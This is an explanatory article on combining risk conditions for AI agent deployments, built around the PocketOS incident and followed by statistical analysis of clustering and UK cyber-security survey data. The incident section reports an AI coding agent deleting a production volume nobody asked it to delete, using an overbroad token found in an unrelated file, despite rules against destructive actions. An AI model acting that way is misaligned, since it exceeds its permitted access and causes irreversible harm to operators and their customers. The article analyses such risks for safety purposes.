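# Clustering of Risky Conditions in AI Agent Deployments, and Why Average Probabilities Mislead

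## How does a harm estimate for an AI agent combine separate conditions?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model carries out a task through actions such as running commands, editing files and calling services over the internet. Agents sometimes take destructive actions by mistake, such as deleting a database. Whether the harm lasts depends largely on how the operator (the person or organisation that runs the agent and controls its permissions) has set up its environment.

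Three conditions matter most. A *missing backup* means that the agent's action would leave no recent copy of the data to restore. *Broad credentials* are keys, tokens or account rights that let the agent do more than its task needs. *Auto-approval* is a setting that lets the agent act without asking a human first. All three are properties of a deployment, which is one agent that one operator has set up in one environment, with its credentials, approval settings and backups.

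Estimating how often agents do lasting harm requires combining the frequencies of these conditions into a single number. The obvious method is to multiply them, and its accuracy depends on whether the conditions tend to occur in the same deployments.

### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS is a small company that makes software for car rental businesses to manage reservations, payments, customer records and vehicles. In April 2026 it stored its data with Railway, a cloud infrastructure provider, and used the AI coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The company's founder, Jer Crane, gives the fullest account of what happened in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

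The agent was working on a routine task in staging, the test copy of a system where developers try out changes before customers see them. It hit a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a volume, a unit of storage on Railway's servers, though nobody had asked for a deletion. For this it needed an API token, a string of characters that proves a program has permission to use a service. It searched for one and found it in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created that token to add and remove web domains, but it also worked for the rest of Railway's interface, including the command that deletes volumes. Crane wrote that he had no idea of this. The agent sent a single request, and Railway's servers executed it at once. By Crane's count this took nine seconds. The volume turned out to hold the production database, the live data that PocketOS's customers relied on.

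The backups were lost too, because Railway kept a volume's backups on the volume itself. Crane later found a warning about this in Railway's documentation. The newest copy he could restore was three months old. The next morning, people arrived to collect cars from businesses that had no record of their bookings, and Crane spent the day rebuilding bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

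Crane had complained that Railway offered no way to limit a token's powers. A few days later Railway published its own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, in which Mahmoud Abdelwahab replied that Railway had several levels of access, that this token had the widest, and that the process for creating tokens had not made the right choice obvious. The disagreement affects who is to blame but hardly changes the risk, since in both accounts the token could do far more than its owner knew. Abdelwahab also explained why the deletion took effect immediately. Customers who deleted a volume through Railway's dashboard had 48 hours to change their minds, but the API had no such delay. Railway (2026) has since added a delay there too.

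Sources disagree about the date of the deletion. *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company* (Leib, ABC News, 2026) dates the incident to Saturday, April 25, but that is the day Crane posted about it. He wrote that it happened "yesterday afternoon", and he put Railway's April 23 announcement on the day before it. The agent therefore deleted the volume on Friday, April 24, the date also given in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1469* and Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*.

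The accounts differ more seriously on how much data was recovered. TechRepublic's *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company’s Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* reports that PocketOS was recovering from the three-month-old backup, with "significant" gaps, and the machine-written summary in the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* still lists significant data loss. Both descriptions fit the situation on Saturday, when Crane wrote his post, but not the following week. Crane announced on Sunday that Railway had recovered the data, and Leib quotes him crediting Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, with restoring it within 30 minutes of learning of the problem. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) describes the restoration as apparently complete. Abdelwahab, speaking for Railway, explicitly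 said that the customer has "all" its data back. Crane confirmed the recovery in more general terms, and nothing he posted afterwards contradicts Railway.

Railway could do this because it keeps disaster backups at another site for every customer, even those who haven't set up backups. According to Abdelwahab, the deletion had also made PocketOS's ordinary backups look unavailable on screen. Neither he nor Cooper specified which copy Railway used. Much of the delay occurred because a support engineer believed a colleague was already handling the ticket, Railway told TechRepublic.

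The approval settings are the least certain part of the account. Crane did not give the agent's mode in his long post. In a later message, which a commenter copied into a Hacker News discussion, he wrote that the agent "wasn't autonomous" and was in Plan Mode. Cursor markets Plan Mode as read-only until the user approves a plan, so if Crane is right, the restriction was on and failed. This is possible, since Crane cites a Cursor employee's admission in December 2025 of a critical bug in how Plan Mode enforced its limits, and some Hacker News users described agents editing files in modes that should have prevented it. Other users did not believe him, and one assumed that PocketOS had let the agent run without any checks, but none of them had logs.

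Operators can loosen approval in Cursor. Cursor's *Auto-review Run Mode* describes a newer setting with fewer prompts, in which commands on an approved list run immediately and a second language model judges those that neither the list nor a restricted environment can handle. The existence of this setting doesn't show what PocketOS had chosen. Neither does the "confession" Crane obtained by asking the agent why it had acted, since a model can produce a plausible explanation without any record of what led to the act. Crane says nobody at PocketOS knowingly approved the deletion, and the public evidence goes no further than that.

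### Layer of protection analysis

Chemical engineers have a standard way of reasoning about accidents like this one, in which several things must all be true before anyone gets hurt. It is called layer of protection analysis, or LOPA. The Center for Chemical Process Safety, which belongs to the American Institute of Chemical Engineers, or AIChE, published the book that set it out in 2001. The analyst takes one accident scenario at a time, estimates how often its starting event occurs, and multiplies by the probability of each further thing that has to go wrong or be in place:

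> harm frequency = initiating event frequency × enabling conditions × failure probabilities of protection layers × conditional modifiers

Only the first quantity on the right has a unit, usually events per year. The others are probabilities, so the result has the same unit. The inputs are rough, often accurate only to the nearest power of ten, and analysts choose them to err on the cautious side.

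The *initiating event* starts the scenario. In a plant, it might be a pump stopping. For an AI agent, it is a destructive action the agent attempts.

An *enabling condition* must be present for a scenario to proceed but does not cause it. If a plant that makes several products runs its one dangerous recipe for one month a year, the analyst would enter one twelfth as the condition's probability. AIChE specifies that an enabling condition is "neither a failure nor a protection layer", and most scenarios have none.

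A *protection layer* is a device, system or action that can stop the scenario independently of the initiating event and of the other layers. The formula uses the probability that the layer fails when needed.

*Conditional modifiers* apply after the loss event, which in a plant is typically a release of hazardous material or energy. They include the chance that leaking gas ignites, that someone is nearby, and that the person is injured.

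PocketOS fits this scheme fairly well, though the classification is not always clear-cut. The initiating event was the agent's attempt to delete a volume. One enabling condition was that a volume the agent treated as part of staging held production data. This was an existing state of the deployment and did not result from a fault or a failed safeguard. Of the three conditions, the token is the closest to an enabling condition in the strict sense, because it was also a standing state, and the request would have failed without it. An engineer could instead call a narrow token a protection layer, since Railway's permission check would then have refused the request, and the arithmetic would be the same.

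Several apparent safeguards did not count as protection layers because they were not independent of the initiating event. PocketOS had given the agent written rules against destructive actions, but the model that had to obey them was the same one whose error started the scenario. The backups were on the same volume as the data, so one request deleted both. Human approval would have counted as a layer, as would a delay before deletion. Railway's offsite copy did count, and it was the only layer that plainly worked, though Crane seems not to have known he had it.

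The conditional modifiers come last. One is timing. Crane lost his database just before a Saturday, when renters were due at the counter, and losing it before a quieter day would have harmed his customers less. Another is how much of the missing data somebody could rebuild from payment records.

The analyst chooses which outcome counts as the loss event. If it is the loss of a live database, PocketOS suffered one, and its backups affected only how long the disruption lasted. If it is the permanent loss of data, PocketOS had a near miss. AIChE requires the analyst to choose the endpoint that matches the risk criteria in use, which for lasting harm is permanent loss.

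Only the broad credentials are beyond dispute in the PocketOS case, although news reports present it as everything going wrong at once. The approval setting is unknown. The backup was missing as far as Crane could tell, but it doesn't count as missing under the definition above, because a recent copy survived and Railway restored it. Crane's answers to a survey would also have been unreliable. On Thursday he would presumably have reported working backups, without knowing that the agent could delete them. On Saturday he would have reported that his newest backup was three months old, when Railway had a recent copy.

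### From one deployment to many

Under AIChE's definition, a missing backup and auto-approval are not enabling conditions, because each is the absence of a protection layer. An analyst looking at a single deployment would check whether the layer exists and, if it does not, enter a failure probability of 1. A missing backup has no frequency in this case, because a single deployment either has a backup or doesn't.

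An estimate for thousands of deployments cannot work like this, because nobody can inspect them all. The analyst has to ask about a deployment picked at random. Suppose that a share *q* of deployments has no usable backup, and that where a backup does exist, restoring from it fails with probability *p*. The chance that the backup layer fails in a randomly chosen deployment is then

> *q* × 1 + (1 − *q*) × *p*

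If 30% of deployments have no backup and 2% of restorations fail, the layer's failure probability is 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.02, or about 0.31. Nearly all of that is *q*, the share of deployments without a backup. Approval works the same way, with *p* as the chance that a human approves a bad command. That chance may well be larger than 2%, and an estimate that leaves it out will be somewhat low.

So population estimates treat all three as conditions that a deployment either has or lacks. How often a condition is present, ignoring the others, is its *marginal probability*. This usage is looser than an engineer would like, but it doesn't affect the arithmetic. It does make it easier to assume independence without checking. In LOPA, somebody has to show that a layer is independent before including it in the formula, while a survey percentage comes with no such test.

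A short calculation shows the method at work. Every number in it is invented. Take 100,000 deployments, in each of which the agent attempts a seriously destructive action on average once in 20 years, a frequency of 0.05 per year. Let 40% of deployments have broad credentials, 30% a missing backup and 25% auto-approval. Let the destroyed data be beyond reconstruction half the time, which is a conditional modifier of 0.5. To keep things simple, assume that a safeguard always works where it exists. Then

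> 0.05 × 0.40 × 0.30 × 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.00075 per deployment per year

or 75 cases of lasting harm a year across the whole population.

No single deployment has the average rate of 0.00075. Under these assumptions, a deployment that lacks any of the three conditions suffers no lasting harm, while one with all three suffers it at a rate of 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.025 a year, or once in 40 years. All 75 cases therefore come from the 3,000 deployments with all three conditions, which make up 3% of the total. This 3% is the *joint probability*, the share of deployments that have all the conditions at once. If the other rates stay the same, the harm estimate is proportional to it.

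The figure of 3,000 deployments comes from multiplication rather than a count. Of 100,000 deployments, 40% (40,000) have broad credentials, 30% of those (12,000) also have no backup, and 25% of those is 3,000. But the 30% and 25% are rates for all deployments, and the calculation applies them to the smaller groups left by the earlier steps. This is right only if the conditions are independent, so that an operator who gives an agent broad credentials is no more likely than anyone else to lack a backup or to let the agent run unasked.

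## Why can multiplying average probabilities give the wrong answer?

Suppose that the conditions are not independent, and that half of the 40,000 deployments with broad credentials have no backup. If 40% of those 20,000 also run on auto-approval, 8,000 deployments have all three conditions instead of 3,000, and the estimate rises from 75 to 200 cases of lasting harm a year. The overall rate of each condition is the same as before, so a survey that measured each one separately would produce the same three percentages in both cases.

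The conditions show *clustering*, which means they occur together more often than they would if they were independent. The *observed-to-expected ratio* measures clustering. It is the joint probability divided by the product of the marginal probabilities, which here is 0.08 / 0.03, or about 2.7. Independent conditions give a ratio of 1.

### Two conditions

Let *X* equal 1 if a deployment has a missing backup and 0 otherwise, and define *Y* the same way for broad credentials. The average of *X* over all deployments is *x*, the marginal probability of a missing backup, and the average of *Y* is *y*. The product *XY* equals 1 only when both conditions are present, so its average is their joint probability.

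The *covariance* of *X* and *Y* is the average of (*X* − *x*)(*Y* − *y*). It is positive when the two conditions tend to be present or absent together. Multiplying out the brackets gives *XY* − *xY* − *yX* + *xy*. The last three terms average −*xy*, −*xy* and +*xy*, which leaves the joint probability minus *xy*. Therefore

> joint probability = *xy* + cov(*X*, *Y*)

Multiplying the marginal probabilities leaves out the covariance. In the case above, *xy* is 0.30 × 0.40 = 0.12 but the joint probability is 0.20, so the covariance is 0.08.

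When the covariance is negative, the product of the average probabilities is higher than the true joint probability. Suppose half of all deployments run in throwaway test environments, where 60% of operators use auto-approval and 20% grant broad credentials. The other half run on live systems, where 20% use auto-approval and 60% grant broad credentials. Each condition has an average rate of 40%, so the product is 0.16. If the two conditions are independent within each half, the joint probability is 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12 in both halves. The covariance is therefore −0.04, and the product overstates the joint probability by a third. Operators would produce this pattern if they loosened one control only where they had tightened another.

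Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, recommend aiming for negative association when designing layers of computer security, so that each layer is strongest against the threats most likely to get past the others. They cite experiments on finding software faults in which combined methods did better than independence would predict. Without such planning, they expect positive association, meaning that the layers tend to fail together. A designer with two versions of a program, each failing once in 1,000 demands, would like to multiply these rates and claim that both fail together once in a million demands. Littlewood and Strigini call such claims "rarely (if ever) correct", because any influence the two versions still share makes them more likely to fail together. The settings of an agent deployment share an obvious influence, the operator who chose them,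 but only data can show how strong it is.

### Three conditions

Add *Z*, which equals 1 under auto-approval and has the average *z*. Each variable can be written as its average plus a deviation, so that *X* = *x* + (*X* − *x*), and multiplying the three together gives eight terms. Three of them contain a single deviation, and these vanish on averaging because deviations from an average cancel out. The other five remain:

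> joint probability = *xyz* + *x* cov(*Y*, *Z*) + *y* cov(*X*, *Z*) + *z* cov(*X*, *Y*) + *T*

The first term is the usual estimate. The last covariance term, *z* cov(*X*, *Y*), counts the extra overlap between missing backups and broad credentials as if auto-approval occurred at its average rate within that overlap. The other two covariance terms do the same for the remaining pairs. The third-order term, *T*, is the average of (*X* − *x*)(*Y* − *y*)(*Z* − *z*). It covers whatever the pairwise covariances don't, such as auto-approval being especially common among operators who have both of the other conditions.

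*T* can be nonzero even when every pair is independent. If you toss two fair coins, the first shows heads half the time, the second shows heads half the time, and the two match half the time. Knowing whether one of these three statements is true doesn't change the probability of either of the others, so all three covariances are zero. The product of the three probabilities is 1/8, but the statements are all true together 1/4 of the time, because two heads always match. *T* is therefore 1/8. If the third statement is instead that the coins differ, the three are never true together and *T* is −1/8.

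Measuring the pairs therefore narrows the range of possible probabilities that all three conditions occur together, but doesn't give an exact value. Three yes/no conditions have eight possible combinations, whose probabilities must add up to 1, so seven numbers can vary freely. Knowing the three marginal probabilities and three covariances still leaves one number free. *The detection of cheating in multiple choice examinations* (2015) makes a similar count for simpler, symmetrical variables and also concludes that three of them need a three-way average.

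*A Practical Guide to Simulating Correlated Binary Outcomes* (Wong and Ben Chaouch, 2026) gives an example with three events whose probabilities are 0.3, 0.5 and 0.6 and whose pairwise correlations are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.6. The paper's solver found probabilities for the eight possible combinations of outcomes that fit these inputs, with a 0.169 probability that all three events occur. Other solutions also fit without making any of the eight probabilities negative, and they put the probability of all three events anywhere from about 0.143 to 0.196. Multiplying the three individual probabilities gives 0.09, well below that range.

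Dahmen, Bos and Helias (2015), in *Correlated fluctuations in strongly-coupled binary networks beyond equilibrium*, modelled networks of neurons that are each either active or inactive, and found that averages and pairwise covariances captured the main features of the networks' behaviour. Whether the same is true of agent deployments depends on how the operators differ.

### Groups with different habits

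Conditions can cluster without any of them causing another if the population contains groups with different rates of those conditions. The statistician G. Udny Yule gave an early example in his textbook *An Introduction to the theory of statistics*. Half of all males and a tenth of all females have some attribute, and within the male line and the female line, a parent's having it has no bearing on whether the child does. Parent and child both have it in 25% of male cases and 1% of female cases, which averages to 13% in a record that mixes the two lines equally. Multiplying the average rate of 30% by itself gives only 9%. Solely because of the mixing, 43% of children in the combined record whose parent has the attribute also have it, compared with 24% of other children.

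*The impact of 'difficulty' variation on the probability of coincident failure* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2004) applies the same mathematics to a nuclear reactor's protection system with two channels, either of which can protect the reactor alone. Some kinds of demand need more working equipment than others, so each channel's failure probability varies with the kind of demand. The chance that both channels fail is the sum, over all kinds of demand, of each kind's share of demands times the two channels' failure probabilities for that kind. This sum equals the product of the two average failure probabilities plus the covariance between the channels' failure probabilities across kinds of demand. If one channel is equally reliable for every kind, the covariance is zero and the product is right, however much the other channel varies. Likewise, for the three conditions of an agent deployment,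 differences between groups can cause an error only if at least two of the three rates vary between groups.

Two invented examples show how large the error can be. In both, the conditions are independent within each group, so all the clustering comes from differences between groups.

Example A has three *segments*, or groups of similar operators. The last column shows the product of the three rates within each segment, and the bottom row shows averages weighted by each segment's share.

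| Segment | Share of deployments | Missing backup | Broad credentials | Auto-approval | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbyist | 60% | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.210 |
| Startup | 30% | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.060 |
| Enterprise | 10% | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.001 |
| All deployments | 100% | 0.455 | 0.59 | 0.43 | 0.144 |

The product of the averages is 0.455 × 0.59 × 0.43, or 0.115. The true joint probability is 0.144, so the observed-to-expected ratio is 1.25. Among 100,000 deployments, 14,400 have all three conditions, and multiplying the averages would miss about 2,900 of them. That error is modest for layer of protection analysis, which uses rough inputs. The example counts every deployment equally, regardless of how valuable its data is.

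In the expansion, the three covariance terms add 0.0333 to the product of 0.1154, and the third-order term subtracts 0.0047. The third-order term is negative because enterprises are far below average on all three conditions. Two negative deviations multiply to a positive number, so this small segment supplies more than half of the covariance between missing backups and broad credentials. But enterprises almost never have all three conditions, so the covariance terms add too much, and the third-order term subtracts the excess.

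Example B has two groups. A careless 5% of deployments have each condition with probability 0.8, and a careful 95% have each with probability 0.01. The average rate of every condition is

> 0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.01 = 0.0495

and its cube is 0.00012. The true joint probability is

> 0.05 × 0.8³ + 0.95 × 0.01³ = 0.0256

which is about 211 times as high. With the attempt rate and reconstruction odds used earlier, 100,000 such deployments would suffer 64 cases of lasting harm a year. The multiplied estimate is one case every three years or so.

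In this example, the third-order term contributes 0.0211, more than four fifths of the total, while the three covariance terms together contribute 0.0044. An analyst who measured every pairwise link perfectly but dropped the third-order term would get 0.0045, which is too low by a factor of almost six. The third-order term is positive this time because the unusual group is far above average on all three variables.

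The correct population figure of 2.56% is far from the probability in either group. A careless deployment has a 51% chance of having all three conditions, twenty times the population figure, while a careful one has a one-in-a-million chance. Of the 100,000 deployments, 2,560 careless ones would have all three conditions, and the odds are about ten to one against even one careful deployment having them. Nearly all the harm that a safeguard could prevent is therefore in the careless deployments, which make up one twentieth of the population.

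*Heterogeneity's Ruses* (Vaupel and Yashin, 1985) describes a related problem in demography. The individuals at highest risk tend to die or drop out first, so the death rate for a whole population can follow a pattern quite unlike that of any group within it. Similarly, if careless operators in Example B stopped using agents after losing data, the average rate of harm could fall even if the remaining operators were no more careful than before.

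Dividing a population into segments removes only the error that comes from differences between the segments. Suppose the hobbyists in Example A are two equal groups, one with rates of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.8 for the three conditions and the other with 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2. Their averages are still 0.6, 0.7 and 0.5, so the other figures used in the table don't change. But the share of hobbyists with all three conditions rises from 0.210 to 0.339, and the ratio for the whole population rises from 1.25 to 1.92. Bishop and colleagues give the same warning about their reactor calculation, which would be too optimistic if failure probabilities varied within a kind of demand.

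### How far off the product can be

Deployments with all three conditions are a subset of those with any one of them, so the joint probability cannot exceed the smallest marginal. Dividing that ceiling by the product shows how badly multiplication can understate the answer. The smallest marginal cancels, leaving

> largest possible ratio = 1 / (product of the other two marginals)

In Example A, the true probability can be at most 1 / (0.59 × 0.455), or 3.7, times the product, however extreme the clustering. In Example B, the limit is 1 / 0.0495², or 408, and the actual ratio is about half that. If all three conditions have the same rate, the largest possible ratio is 4 at a rate of 50%, 100 at 10%, and 10,000 at 1%.

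The joint probability of three conditions also has a minimum, which is the sum of their marginal probabilities minus 2, or zero if that result is negative. If each condition is present in 90% of deployments, at most 30% can lack at least one, so at least 70% have all three. The product, 0.729, then cannot be far off in either direction. In Examples A and B the minimum is zero, so the marginals alone do not rule out the possibility that the three conditions never occur together.

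How much overlap a correlation coefficient implies also depends on how rare the conditions are. The coefficient is the covariance divided by the product of the two variables' standard deviations. In Example A, it is 0.12 for missing backups and broad credentials. Most people would call that weak, and the two conditions coincide only 11% more often than independence predicts. But if each condition had a rate of 1%, the same correlation would make them coincide about 13 times as often as independence predicts. The coefficient also can't always reach 1, and Wong and Ben Chaouch give the limits set by the conditions' individual rates. If one condition has a rate of 5% and another a rate of 50%, a coefficient of 0.2 would mean nearly complete overlap, because the correlation is only about 0.23 even when every deployment with the rarer condition also has the more common one.

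An analyst with some information about groups can lower the ceiling on the joint probability. Bishop and colleagues assume that the analyst knows how one failure probability varies between groups but knows only the average of the other. In the worst case, the second failure is concentrated as much as possible in the group where the first is most likely, then in the next such group, until the average is used up. In Example A, suppose the analyst knows the rate of broad credentials in each segment but only the average rate of missing backups, 0.455. Hobbyists make up 60% of deployments, so the deployments with missing backups could all be among them, and 70% of hobbyists have broad credentials. The joint probability is then at most 0.455 × 0.7, or about 0.32, compared with the simple ceiling of 0.455. The true figure is 0.298. This method, like the examples, requires the two conditions to be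 independent within each segment.

Errors of this size can put risks in the wrong order. Cox (2008), in *Risk Analysis*, criticised a formula used to set priorities for protecting American infrastructure from terrorism, in which risk is threat times vulnerability times consequence. One fault he listed was that the formula does not adjust for correlations between the three factors. For example, an analyst might compare Example B with a population in which the three conditions are independent and each has a rate of 10%. Multiplying the marginals gives 0.00012 for Example B and 0.001 for the other population, so Example B looks about eight times safer. Its true joint probability is more than 25 times that of the other population. If the analyst first discarded every combination with an estimated probability below one in a thousand, to keep the work manageable, Example B would be discarded.

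### Probabilities that are uncertain

The same error arises when a rate is the same in every deployment but the analyst is unsure what it is. George Apostolakis and Stan Kaplan described this in 1981 in "Pitfalls in risk calculations", and nuclear engineers now call it the *state-of-knowledge correlation*. Drouin, Gilbertson and colleagues explain it for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission in *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* (2017). A PRA is a probabilistic risk assessment, the nuclear industry's method for estimating how often a reactor accident will happen.

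Their example has two similar valves side by side, and the system fails only if neither opens. Engineers estimate the failure probability of both from the same pool of records. If those records make this kind of valve look more reliable than it is, the estimate is too low for both valves at once. The probability that both fail is the square of a single uncertain number, which Drouin and colleagues call *X*. Its average is

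> average of *X*² = (average of *X*)² + variance of *X*

The variance measures how uncertain the number is, and it takes the place of the covariance in the earlier calculation. With the data from Apostolakis and Kaplan, the average of *X* is 0.0015 and its square is about 0.0000023. The average of *X*² is 0.000006, so squaring the average gives a result that is too low by a factor of 2.7. It also understates the variance of the result by a factor of about 50, which makes the estimate look far more certain than it is. The error in the average grows with the number of linked probabilities and with the uncertainty about them. A computer simulation can avoid these errors by drawing one value for the failure probability in each run and using it for both valves.

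This can happen even when the valves do not influence each other and, given their true failure probability, fail independently. Drouin and colleagues therefore distinguish the state-of-knowledge correlation from common-cause failure, in which a single event disables several components. They advise analysts to account for both, since correcting for one does not correct for the other.

An estimate for AI agents could easily go wrong in this way, because a single survey might supply all three rates. Suppose the survey finds each condition in 10% of deployments, but the analyst thinks there is an even chance that the respondents were unusually careful and the real rates are 50%. Assume that the conditions are independent across deployments in either case, so that clustering doesn't affect the result. The average estimate for each rate is 30%, and its cube is 0.027. But the joint probability is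 either 0.1³ = 0.001 or 0.5³ = 0.125, which average 0.063, more than twice as high. The errors could also be linked because an owner may be unaware of several weaknesses at once. Jer Crane of PocketOS, for example, didn't know about the weaknesses in either his backups or his token.

The arithmetic is the same as in Example B, but in Example B both groups exist, and some deployments have a 51% chance of meeting all three conditions. When the rate is uncertain, only one of the possible rates is true, and 0.063 is an average over the possibilities. Better data would reduce this uncertainty and the error it causes, but even a perfect survey of Example B would find the same two groups and the same covariance.

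The state-of-knowledge correlation often matters little in practice for a whole nuclear plant. Choi (2017) cites a 2004 Electric Power Research Institute review in *How to Treat SOKC Effects in PSA Quantification*. In that review, accounting for the correlation changed the estimated frequency of core damage very little. Choi gives two reasons. Many different accident sequences contribute to the total, and only some of them involve linked estimates. Plants also collect records on their own equipment, so they rely less on shared data. The first reason hardly applies to AI agents, because their estimate depends on a single combination of three conditions. The second would apply only if analysts had separate, reliable sources for each of the three rates.

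## Do weak security controls cluster in organisations generally?

Examples A and B used invented rates. DSIT's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026) is the most useful source of real ones. It gives the share of British organisations that have each of several security controls and the share that have all of them. Few of these controls relate to AI, but the figures show whether organisations that lack one control tend to lack others.

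### Who answered

The research company Ipsos surveyed 2,112 businesses and 1,085 registered charities for the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) between August and December 2025, nearly all by telephone. Interviewers asked to speak to the senior person with the most responsibility for cyber security. In micro businesses, which have fewer than ten employees, only 3% of these people worked in IT.

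Ipsos picked organisations at random but included extra medium and large businesses, then weighted the answers to match the national mix. According to DSIT, 81% of businesses are micro, 16% are small (10 to 49 employees), 3% are medium (50 to 249) and 1% are large. The sample contained 155 large businesses, so figures for that group are less precise.

The survey did not include sole traders or hobbyists, so it doesn't cover many of the people who run AI agents. Ipsos also completed interviews with only 7% of the businesses it tried, or 13% after adjusting for unusable numbers and ineligible businesses. If organisations with neglected security were less willing to talk about it, the true rates are lower than the published ones.

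### Five basic controls

Cyber Essentials is a government-backed certificate for organisations with basic controls in five areas. DSIT matched each area to one survey answer and published the share of organisations with all five controls, whether or not they held the certificate. DSIT did not calculate the share expected if the controls were independent, but multiplying its published rates for the five controls gives that figure.

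| | All businesses | Charities | Large businesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network firewalls | 74% | 45% | 93% |
| Security controls on the organisation's devices | 61% | 42% | 91% |
| Admin and access rights restricted to specific users | 73% | 65% | 96% |
| Up-to-date malware protection | 81% | 63% | 93% |
| Policy to apply security updates within 14 days | 34% | 20% | 73% |
| **Product of the five rates** | 9% | 1.5% | 55% |
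| **Actual share with all five** | 24% | 13% | 70% |
| **Observed-to-expected ratio** | 2.6 | 8.4 | 1.3 |

All three groups show clustering. Sampling error is too small to explain the result for businesses as a whole. Even if every business rate were 2.6 percentage points higher, the survey's widest margin of error for that group, their product would rise only to 11%.

The ratios are hard to compare because each has a different maximum. The maximum is about 3.7 for all businesses and 13 for charities, but only 1.32 for large businesses, so their ratio of 1.27 is close to the limit. An easier comparison is the share of organisations with an update policy, the rarest of the five controls, that also have the other four. This share is about 71% for all businesses, compared with the 27% expected if the controls were independent. For charities it is 65% compared with 8%, and for large businesses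 96% compared with 76%.

Differences in business size can produce clustering, as the segments did in Example A, but they explain little of it here. All five controls are present in 51% of medium businesses and 70% of large ones, but there are so few of these businesses that they contribute only about 2 percentage points of the overall 24%. About 22% of businesses with under 50 employees must therefore have all five. Independence would predict at most 9% for them, because medium and large businesses are more likely than average to have each control, which puts the rates among smaller businesses slightly below average. The controls probably cluster among micro businesses too. Even if small businesses did as well as medium ones, about 17% of micro businesses would need to have all five controls to bring the overall figure to 24%.

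The certificate is another possible cause, since an organisation working towards it would adopt the five controls together. But only 5% of businesses hold it. Even if all of those have the five controls, about 20% of the remaining businesses do too, whereas multiplying their rates for the individual controls gives 7.5%.

An outside contractor could have a larger effect, because a competent one would probably set up several controls at once. External cyber security providers are used by 48% of businesses. The published tables don't break down the controls by whether a business has a provider, but researchers could do so using the anonymised answers that DSIT is depositing in the UK Data Archive.

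### None of ten, or all ten

An agent does lasting harm where every safeguard is missing, but the figures for the five controls count organisations that have all of them. For two conditions this makes no difference, because the covariance is the same whether one counts their presence or their absence. With three or more, organisations that have every control can be more common than independence would predict without the same being true of organisations that have none.

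The survey has data on both extremes for another piece of government guidance, the 10 Steps to Cyber Security. DSIT used the answers to judge whether each organisation had taken key actions in ten areas. The rates for businesses range from 16% for reviewing the risks from suppliers to 88% for backing up data. The other areas include staff training (19%), risk assessment (30%) and two-factor authentication (47%). If the ten were independent, the share of businesses with none of them would be

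> 0.70 × 0.81 × 0.71 × 0.19 × 0.66 × 0.53 × 0.12 × 0.52 × 0.68 × 0.84 = 0.00095

or about 0.1%. DSIT reports that 94% of businesses had acted in at least one area, which leaves 6% with none, some 60 times the prediction. Among charities, independence predicts 1.1% and the survey implies 20%.

Businesses with all ten are also far more common than they would be under independence. The expected share is about one in 22,000, but DSIT found 3%. The excess remains within size classes. Among medium businesses, 13% have all ten, compared with an expected 1.3%, and among large businesses 30% do, compared with an expected 9%.

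In the middle of the range, however, assuming independence gives almost the right figure. It predicts that 42% of businesses will have acted in five or more areas, and DSIT found 41%. An analyst who checked only this figure would conclude that the ten areas were independent. Clustering moves businesses from the middle towards the two ends, but the average stays at 4.2 areas per business. Because a threshold of five is close to that average, the movements up and down roughly cancel out. They do not cancel out among large businesses, whose average is 8. About 10% of large businesses had acted in fewer than five areas, while independence predicts less than 1%.

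### Clustering in the answers

Some of this pattern could come from how people answered the questions. Interviewers read out a single list of 15 rules and controls and asked which ones the organisation had. DSIT used the answers to assess all five Cyber Essentials controls, four of the ten steps and part of another step. Respondents could answer "don't know" to the whole list, and DSIT counted them as lacking the controls when it worked out who had all five and who had taken each step. One uninformed respondent could therefore make an organisation look as if it had none of the listed controls.

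Answers of "don't know" to the whole list cannot account for all of the clustering. Backups were on the same list, and 88% of businesses reported having some kind, so at most 12% can have answered this way. If all 12% did, and the five controls were independent among the other businesses, 15% of businesses would have all five, but the actual share is 24%. For charities, where up to 28% could have answered this way, the same calculation gives 6%, compared with an actual 13%.

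The result for large businesses is weaker. Since 96% of them reported restricting admin rights, at most 4% can have answered "don't know", but that would be enough to raise the prediction from 55% to 65%. This is within the margin of error of the actual figure, which is 70% plus or minus almost 8 points. The gap between the predicted and actual shares with all ten steps is more certain. If 4% had given no useful answer to any of the relevant questions, the predicted share would rise only from 9% to 13%, and DSIT found 30%.

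This problem most affects the figure of 6% of businesses with none of the ten steps. In principle, the respondents for all of these businesses could simply not have known. Some probably didn't, given that 22% of businesses could not say whether they had insurance against cyber attacks. The sixtyfold excess of businesses with none of the steps is therefore much less reliable than the shortage in the middle range, which must exist if there is an excess of businesses with all ten.

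Overstatement is harder to rule out. A respondent who wants to make a good impression might say yes to everything, which would produce clustering at the top even if the real controls were independent. DSIT acknowledges the risk of flattering answers but cannot measure it, because nobody inspected the organisations' systems.

The answers about backups give some reassurance that large numbers of respondents were not simply agreeing to every item. The list had separate items for backing up to a cloud service (74% of businesses) and backing up by other means (48%). Since 88% had at least one of these, 74 + 48 − 88, or 34%, had both. Independence predicts about 36%, so the two kinds of backup do not cluster. However, many businesses may treat one as a substitute for the other, and this could be hiding some overstatement.

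About 32% of businesses had used security monitoring tools, and 33% said they monitored user activity. DSIT found that 48% did at least one of these, so 17% did both, compared with about 11% if the two were independent. This pair comes from different questions, so careless answers to a single list can't explain the gap. DSIT's summary puts user monitoring at 30% instead of 33%, but the overlap would still be about one and a half times the level expected under independence.

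### Larger organisations and AI users

Large businesses have higher rates for most security controls, but the gap varies by control. Admin rights are restricted in 96% of large businesses, compared with 73% of all businesses. Backups hardly vary with size. They are in place at 88% of all businesses, 95% of medium businesses and 90% of large ones, with a margin of error of about 5 points for large businesses.

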